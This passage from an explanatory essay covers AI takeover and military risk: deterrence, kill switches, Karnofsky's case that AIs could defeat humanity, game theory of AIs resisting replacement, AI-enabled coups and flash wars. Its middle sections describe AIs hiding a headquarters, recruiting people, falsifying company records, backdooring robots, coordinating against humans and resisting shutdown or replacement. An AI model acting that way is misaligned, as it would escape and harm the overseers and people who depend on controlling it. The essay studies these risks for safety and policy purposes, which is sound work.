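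A richer state can afford spare data centres, deeper bunkers and more air defence, but it may also have more to lose, because large data centres are valuable targets that cannot move. The United Arab Emirates reported stopping about 94% of attacking drones early in the 2026 war with Iran. At that rate, about six of every 100 drones would get through. Whether six hits would stop a project depends on the weapons and the building, but a poorer attacker could threaten it without matching the defender's budget.

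#### Escalation

A state whose data centre is attacked might retaliate against other kinds of targets. *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who does not know about it. A government that regarded its AI project as ordinary research could see the strike as unprovoked aggression. If both sides had nuclear weapons, a conventional attack could then start a nuclear war.

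Proponents can answer that an unrestrained race is dangerous too. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that the race itself would raise the risk of escalation. The question is then which danger is greater, and nobody has a good way to measure either. The paper proposes cooperation as an alternative to both.

The paper also warns that in a long standoff, states might want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police their rivals, and that training for this could make the systems more likely to seek power. If so, deterrence could prevent one country from dominating the others while making it harder for people to keep control of AI.

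MAIM seems most likely to work against a large, visible project whose owner still controls it. Once an AI has copied itself to computers in many countries, including the attacker's own, bombing one data centre may achieve very little, and threatening the AI's former owner may achieve nothing.

### Preparing before a crisis

Other proposals rely less on weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and coordinate with governments and AI safety institutes. This would address a recurring problem for players in the Robot Insurgency exercises, who found that companies held much of the expertise and information they needed.

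Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI without trying to win the race or slow it down. They would make the country's AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also makes resilience a core part of national AI strategy. Resilience is attractive partly because a government can build it without knowing who will attack. Manual controls at a waterworks are useful against a rogue AI, a foreign army's hackers or a failed software update.

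Companies are also working on shutdown systems for AI itself. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A successful test on an AI that does not try to escape would not show that they could.

Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the Robot Insurgency scenario with more carefully prepared options. Players might be able to trace the attack quickly, or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing the new runs with the old ones could show whether these advantages change officials' decisions. Engineers would need to test on real machines whether a shutdown switch stops a hijacked robot, because in an exercise the designers decide whether it works.

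## Arguments over who would control capable machine forces

Even if engineers could build a reliable shutdown switch, somebody would have to control it. That might be a government, a company or a small group planning a coup, and a capable AI might take the switch from any of them. Nobody has seen this happen with a capable machine army, so people argue mostly from assumptions, and partly from history and present-day drones. Some people focus on an AI with aims of its own. Others assume that the machines would obey, and ask whom they would obey and whether that person could keep up with them.

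### Whether human-level AI could defeat everyone

Holden Karnofsky's claim that AI could defeat humanity, which came up in Lee's discussion with readers, comes from his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). By defeat he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks they could do this without being more intelligent than people. He leaves aside why they would want to, and simply assumes that they coordinate against humanity. His argument then needs four premises:

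1. There would be an enormous number of AIs, each about as capable as a skilled person.
2. They could get money and other resources.
3. They could find a base that was safe from attack and shutdown.
4. From there, they could obtain enough weapons to defeat everyone else.

#### The number of copies

Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level model takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second:

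10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

He takes his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be about 30 million copies, more than the world's roughly 20 million active-duty soldiers. One reader of the essay checked the premise another way. Spending as much on running a language model as on training it produces roughly as much text as the model learned from, which for a large model is a significant part of the internet. The reader largely accepted the premise but expected the number of copies to level off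 as developers ran out of data.

The comparison with soldiers is still misleading, because a copy can do only what a person could do remotely from a computer. Three hundred million copies could do a great deal of research, but they could not physically guard a building.

#### Money

Karnofsky expects the copies to work as scientists, engineers and financial traders, and to rent more computers with what they earn. If 300 million copies each earned $10,000 a year, their combined income would be $3 trillion, twice the US defence budget request for fiscal year 2027.

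However, so many new workers would push down the price of their work, and the income would belong to the companies running them. To have money of their own, the AIs would need to steal it, hide some of their earnings, or work through people who held accounts for them. The number of copies is therefore a better guide to their owners' future wealth than to how much the AIs could spend on a war.

#### A safe base

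Karnofsky accepts that if everyone realised what was happening, people could destroy most of the AIs by attacking the few sites that house most servers. The AIs would therefore need at least one "headquarters". They might use money, threats or promises to recruit people who would rent servers and land in their own names. They might also falsify a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing ordinary work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

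This argument partly answers Lee, who thought somebody would notice an AI building an army. Officials have little reason to investigate a company that rents servers and has human directors, but a drone factory is much harder to explain. The argument is therefore more convincing about hiding AIs than about hiding their weapons.

Keeping the number of AIs small might not help. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny fraction of the world's computers, a single AI that escaped would find plenty of spare capacity and few competitors, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

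Another reader doubted that an AI could hide for long, because people would build other AIs in the meantime and one of those might defeat it. To prevent that, it would have to seize the world's most powerful computers early, and people would notice. When someone else suggested that it might need to hide for only ten weeks, the reader answered that it could not get the robots it needed to replace human workers in that time.

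Karnofsky expects warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time, since civil wars can start suddenly despite warning signs. This seems right but incomplete, because the players in RAND's exercises knew they were under attack and still did not know what to switch off.

#### Weapons

People would begin with nearly all the world's weapons. A hidden factory that started with 1,000 robots and doubled that number every year would need about 14 years to reach 20 million, and someone would very likely notice before then. Davidson and Hadshar consider that growth rate possible for an automated economy.

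Taking over machines that people have already built would be much faster. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AI in charge of cars, robots and military drones because it is profitable or useful. The AIs could behave well for years while their numbers grew, and could help design robots with backdoors. So people's head start in weapons would be a large advantage only if enough of the weapons worked without AI. Karnofsky also mentions biological weapons, which would not require an army and fall outside a comparison of conventional forces.

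#### Power stations and spare parts

AIs also need electricity and working computers. One reader pointed out that an AI that destroyed civilisation would soon lose its power supply, so it would have to replace people with robots or force people to keep working, which would probably also take robots. The reader estimated that the AI would need many thousands of robots with human physical abilities to run power stations, drive fuel trucks and build more robots, and that a million would probably be enough.

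Another reader replied that the AIs would not need a whole economy at first, because they could use the existing stock of chips, perhaps for 30 years, and take parts from abandoned machines. How many chips would last that long depends on how quickly they fail. If 5% failed each year, about 21% would still work after 30 years, enough to run about 64 million of an initial 300 million copies. If 10% failed each year, only about 4% would still work, enough for about 13 million. The stock of chips therefore seems a smaller problem than the fuel and repairs that a power station needs every week.

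This objection is strong today, when robots fail at most everyday tasks. It would be much weaker if companies built millions of capable robots for ordinary business reasons.

#### Whether the AIs would act together

All four premises assume that the AIs cooperate. Several readers thought this was the weakest part of the argument, because AIs belonging to different companies might have different goals and no reason to trust one another. Companies would also use AI to monitor their AIs. One reader added that anything that helped AIs trust each other would also help people check on them. For example, if AIs plotted by email, a person could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plans.

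Karnofsky replied that his essay did not cover whether AIs would team up, but that he would be extremely nervous if their failure to coordinate were the main thing keeping people safe. Another reader thought that AIs with different goals might form a coalition for a shared benefit, as people do. Coordination would be easiest among copies of one model, which might all have the same goals, so a world that relied on a single model would be more exposed to coordinated AIs than one that relied on many.

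His argument is therefore persuasive if people have already given control of robots, weapons and the power supply to AIs that share a goal. It also shows that AIs that exist only on servers and depend on humans for repairs could conceivably defeat them, but it gives little reason to think this likely.

### Whether trade would pay better than war

An AI that could win a war might still be better off avoiding one. The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that war would be a poor choice for AIs because they would gain more by bargaining. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops this idea using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

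This argument concerns AIs of moderate power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, and a high-power AI could reliably defeat humanity, so neither faces a difficult strategic choice. A moderate-power AI has roughly human abilities and would have some chance of winning a war against humanity, but fighting one would be risky for it.

#### Why both sides might attack

The conflict starts with ownership, because the law treats an AI as its company's property. A company has good reason to replace an AI that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. An AI that expects to be replaced has reason to resist, and threatening to punish it achieves little because it already expects to be shut down.

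In Salib and Goldstein's model, humanity and the AIs can each attack or ignore the other. The table gives the AIs' payoff first and humanity's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans do not attack, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

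The payoffs are based on four assumptions: an attacker can gain from winning, war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, striking first is an advantage, and war destroys the most when both sides attack. The advantage of striking first is doubtful if AIs have spread across many computers, because a first strike by humans might then achieve little.

#### Promises that courts can enforce

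A treaty against war would not solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish that side.

Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while still letting people make them work. In their example, obedient AIs then get 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AIs prefer this to the 1,000 they would get from fighting back, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving the AIs alone.

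But this peace is fragile. The AIs need more than 1,000 and people need more than 3,000, so there has to be more than 4,000 to divide. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides. People might also withdraw the right later, since they give something up by leaving it in place.

Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in return for computing power. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. If each side gains 3 from every deal, 1,667 deals bring it 5,001, slightly more than it would gain from a successful surprise attack.

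#### What the argument needs

Both sides have to be patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which treats a payoff as worth less the later it comes, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. This holds only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction r less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ r. With a discount of 0.05% per trade, the total is 6,000, and it passes 5,000 after about 3,600 trades. With a discount of 0.1%, the total never exceeds 3,000, so attacking has the larger payoff. A small chance that the relationship will end after each trade has the same effect. The argument also fails if both sides know which trade will be the last.

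Trust is necessary too. Even when peaceful trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If trade is worth 6,000, a side should trade only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other side will trade is enough. So contracts can make peace possible, but they don't guarantee it.

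The most important assumption is that people can offer the AIs something they could not get by winning. In the model, the winner gets 5,000 and nothing more, while trade keeps creating wealth. But an AI that captured automated factories could keep using them. Suppose AIs would hold 60% of the economy in peacetime. If they have a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the economy, they can expect to hold the equivalent of 72% of the present economy (0.9 × 0.8), so war is better for them. With a 50% chance of winning, they can expect 40% and should prefer peace.

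Human work could reverse the first result. If people's work makes the economy 25% larger, the AIs' peacetime share is worth 75%, slightly more than they would expect from the war. Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful even if AIs were better at everything. An AI that can earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines should not spend an hour repairing a pump if a person will do it for $30. This principle, called comparative advantage, is a good reason to hire people while AI labour is scarce. But if a simple robot can repair the pump for $5, the person may not earn enough to live on.

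One of Karnofsky's readers argued that the losers of past conquests often survived partly because the winners wanted their labour, and that AIs with capable robots would not want it.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict. In a randomised trial, Israelis given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. All these studies concern people who needed one another's goods and could not copy themselves, so they are fairly weak evidence about AIs.

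#### Rights and the off-switch

Giving AIs property could conflict with being able to switch them off. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the computing power it needs to exist, and that nobody should be able to take these away. It argues that AIs would keep such an agreement because it would protect them from each other as well as from people. This is plausible if there are many AIs of similar strength, but an AI much stronger than the rest would need that protection less.

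*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes letting people confine or destroy a dangerous AI after a fair legal process, possibly putting it in quarantine first. The proposal works only if people accept the expense and AIs accept limits on their freedom. It seems better for human control because people would keep the means to stop an AI. But a trial takes time, so most of the protection would have to come from the quarantine.

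### Soldiers who can refuse

AIs could be dangerous even if they obeyed their owners perfectly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that replacing soldiers with machines would remove an old check on power, because soldiers can refuse orders. A few powerful people could then seize and rule a country.

Anyone planning a coup today needs many people to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance that all three obey is about 51%. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, but with machines the plotters still have fewer people to persuade.

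Present-day robots do not remove this check. If each armed ground robot needs two or three people to operate and service it, as in the earlier cost example, a force of 100,000 robots needs about 250,000 people. Any of them could refuse to help, or could tell a journalist. At $29,000 each, the robots would cost $2.9 billion, which a very rich person could afford. If software let one person supervise 1,000 robots, and other robots did the repairs, 100 loyal people could run a force of the same size and about the same cost.

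#### The end of the age of the gun

Noah Smith, an economics writer, made an early version of this argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, a Quartz article he dates to 2013. He writes that the best soldiers in 1400 were nobles who had trained all their lives to fight on horseback. Guns then let a farmer with two weeks' training kill one of them. Rulers came to depend on large numbers of ordinary people, and cheap rifles such as the AK-47 still allow guerrillas to resist rich countries.

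Smith thinks autonomous drones could reverse this once they cost less than infantry. He argues that even Stalin and Mao had to keep some popular support, but the owners of a robot army would not. He compares such a country to oil states, whose governments get their income from natural resources instead of their people's work. If robots did both the work and the fighting, rulers would not need the population as taxpayers or soldiers.

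Smith's history is only partly convincing. In a later essay, *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), he writes that armies with guns grew from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of men by the 1600s, and that the states that collected taxes best tended to win. So guns also strengthened governments that could pay for large armies. Rulers needed more people than before, but many of those people had little say in government. Smith himself lists the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship as other possible causes of greater freedom.

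In the 2025 essay, Smith claims that the war in Ukraine has vindicated his prediction. He was right about the importance of drones, but he notes that people still pilot most of them and that skilled operators are in short supply. The political part of his prediction, that a few people could rule over many, depends on autonomy that armies do not yet have. Russia's uncrewed force, for example, still needs tens of thousands of personnel.

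#### Cheap drones and small groups

Scharre agreed in his interview with Rodriguez that cheap drones help smaller groups more than larger ones. Ukraine, for example, largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with explosive drone boats, spending a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage several warships worth hundreds of millions.

This claim and Smith's can both be true because they concern different kinds of small group. Cheap drones help a poor group against an opponent that relies on ships, tanks and infantry. If both sides use autonomous drones, neither needs many people, and the side that can buy more drones has the advantage. Smith suggests in the 2025 essay that wars might be decided by which economy produces more drones, and he expects war to depend more on capital as machines replace soldiers. Rebels could therefore do well against today's armies but lose to a rich government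 that had automated its army.

#### Safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that AI developers train their systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check those systems for secret loyalties. They also propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person be allowed to command enough of it to seize power.

Training machines to refuse illegal orders would replace the soldier's conscience with a written rule. A rule can be more reliable than a frightened soldier, but whoever controls the software might remove it from every machine at once. The machines would also have to judge whether an order was legal, perhaps while two politicians each claimed to be president. A machine that can refuse its commander for a good reason might also refuse for a bad one, so this safeguard against human plotters depends on developers having largely solved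 the problem of giving AI the right goals.

Dividing command is simpler and does not require the machines to have good judgement. It is also easier to check, since inspectors can count how many robots each commander controls.

#### Whether many owners would balance one another

If many people and organisations own robots, they might stop any one of them from taking over. Lanchester's square law, which treats a force's strength as proportional to the square of its size, shows roughly when this would work. Suppose one owner has 40% of a country's robots, six others have 10% each, and all the robots are equally good. If the six fight together, their strength is 60² = 3,600 against 40² = 1,600, and they win easily. If the largest owner can fight them one at a time, it beats all six and still has about 32% of the country's original total (the square root of 1,600 − 6 × 100).

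A balance between owners therefore depends on whether they are willing to help each other quickly. It would also fail if all their robots shared software that one owner or attacker could control.

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power does not help much if the AIs themselves have different goals from people and cooperate with each other. Seven owners who all rely on disloyal machines have no more control than one owner who does. But having many owners could be a good defence against a human dictator, the danger Smith fears most.

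### When fighting becomes too fast

The owner of an obedient force could also lose control because the fighting is too fast. Some warships can fire at missiles automatically. Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects such automatic fire to spread over the next several decades, until thousands of drones on each side react to one another along an entire front. People might then be able to change the general plan but not intervene in each move, like coaches on the sideline.

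He thinks the biggest change would be in how forces are commanded. Armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 people individually. Networked drones would not have this limit. He compares a swarm to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which human teams could not organise but machines might.

A cautious army could come under pressure to copy a reckless one by letting machines act without human approval. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors used machines that made decisions faster, but badly. Speed helps only if the decisions are good enough, so a fast army that often attacked decoys might still lose. But if an enemy can launch and land a strike before an officer has finished reading a report, an army that waits for approval will be hit before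 it can respond.

#### Flash wars

Scharre compares machine forces to automated stock trading programs, which react within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden crashes. He worries about a "flash war" that escalates in the same way.

Suppose two automated forces respond to each other every two seconds, and each response is 10% stronger than the last. If an officer needs a minute to understand what is happening and order a halt, the forces will have responded 30 times by then, and their attacks will be about 17 times as strong (1.1³⁰). If they respond every ten seconds instead, they will have responded only six times, and their attacks will be less than twice as strong.

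Stock exchanges can stop trading when prices move too far. Scharre calls such "circuit breakers" vital for military AI but sees no good way to pause a war. An exchange can stop all trading, but an army that stops alone leaves its enemy free to continue. An army could still set limits in advance, for example by letting a swarm fire only a fixed number of shots before a person must approve more. This would limit the damage from a mistake, but in a real battle the swarm might use up its approved shots and have to wait.

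With more time, people can question a machine's warning. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to think. He decided not to report the launch to his superiors because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. If both sides had relied on automatic responses, his suspicion would have come too late.

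Buying better machines would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a rich army can afford faster ones. It may also make the winner harder to predict because, as Scharre points out, governments can count an enemy's tanks but cannot easily tell whose software is better.

Scharre does not think the outcome is inevitable. American officers generally want people to keep control, and he thinks human judgement would have value even if AI could think better. Militaries have rarely used the automatic modes of air defences in war, though US Patriot batteries attacked friendly forces in 2003. Present-day evidence shows that machine-speed defence is possible and sometimes goes wrong, but it gives little indication of how two large autonomous forces would interact.

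### When wealth protects human control

People often assume they could draw on their wealth to defeat the machines. That is reasonable if they can still use the wealth after the machines stop obeying.

| What people own | What happens if the machines stop obeying |
|---|---|
| Power stations, mines and factories that staff can run by hand | People can keep producing and cut off the machines' supplies |
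| Weapons with human crews | People can still fight |
| Automated factories | The factories can build and repair robots for the other side |
| Money and shares | They buy only what other people still control |

Legal ownership matters little in the third row. A company may own a robot factory, but it needs police or soldiers to enforce its claim, and they may have to fight robots that the factory made.

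Automation can therefore make a country richer and less secure at the same time. Suppose one country produces $10 trillion a year, 80% of it in automated industries, and another produces $4 trillion, 25% of it automated. If all the machines stop obeying, people in the first country keep $2 trillion of production against the machines' $8 trillion, while people in the second keep $3 trillion against $1 trillion. The second country is much poorer, but its people are better able to fight the machines, and more of its workers remember how to do things by hand.

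The richer country would be safer if people could switch off its automated industries without ruining themselves. It would still be worse off than its neighbour with the machines off, but the machines would produce nothing for the other side. As in RAND's exercises, this depends on a switch that works even on machines that resist being shut down, and on manual backups that make a government willing to use the switch.

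The risks also depend on how many people control the off switch. If only six did, they could protect themselves against a rebellious AI and still use obedient machines against everyone else. If any of thousands of officials could use it, a coup would be harder, but a spy or a mistake could disable the country's defences.

Wealth seems most useful while AIs still depend on people. A rich country can then afford manual controls, spare equipment, separate suppliers and crews for its older weapons. But it has to train and pay people for work that machines could do more cheaply, so companies and governments would be tempted to cut this spending, as American missile makers cut their spare capacity after the Cold War.
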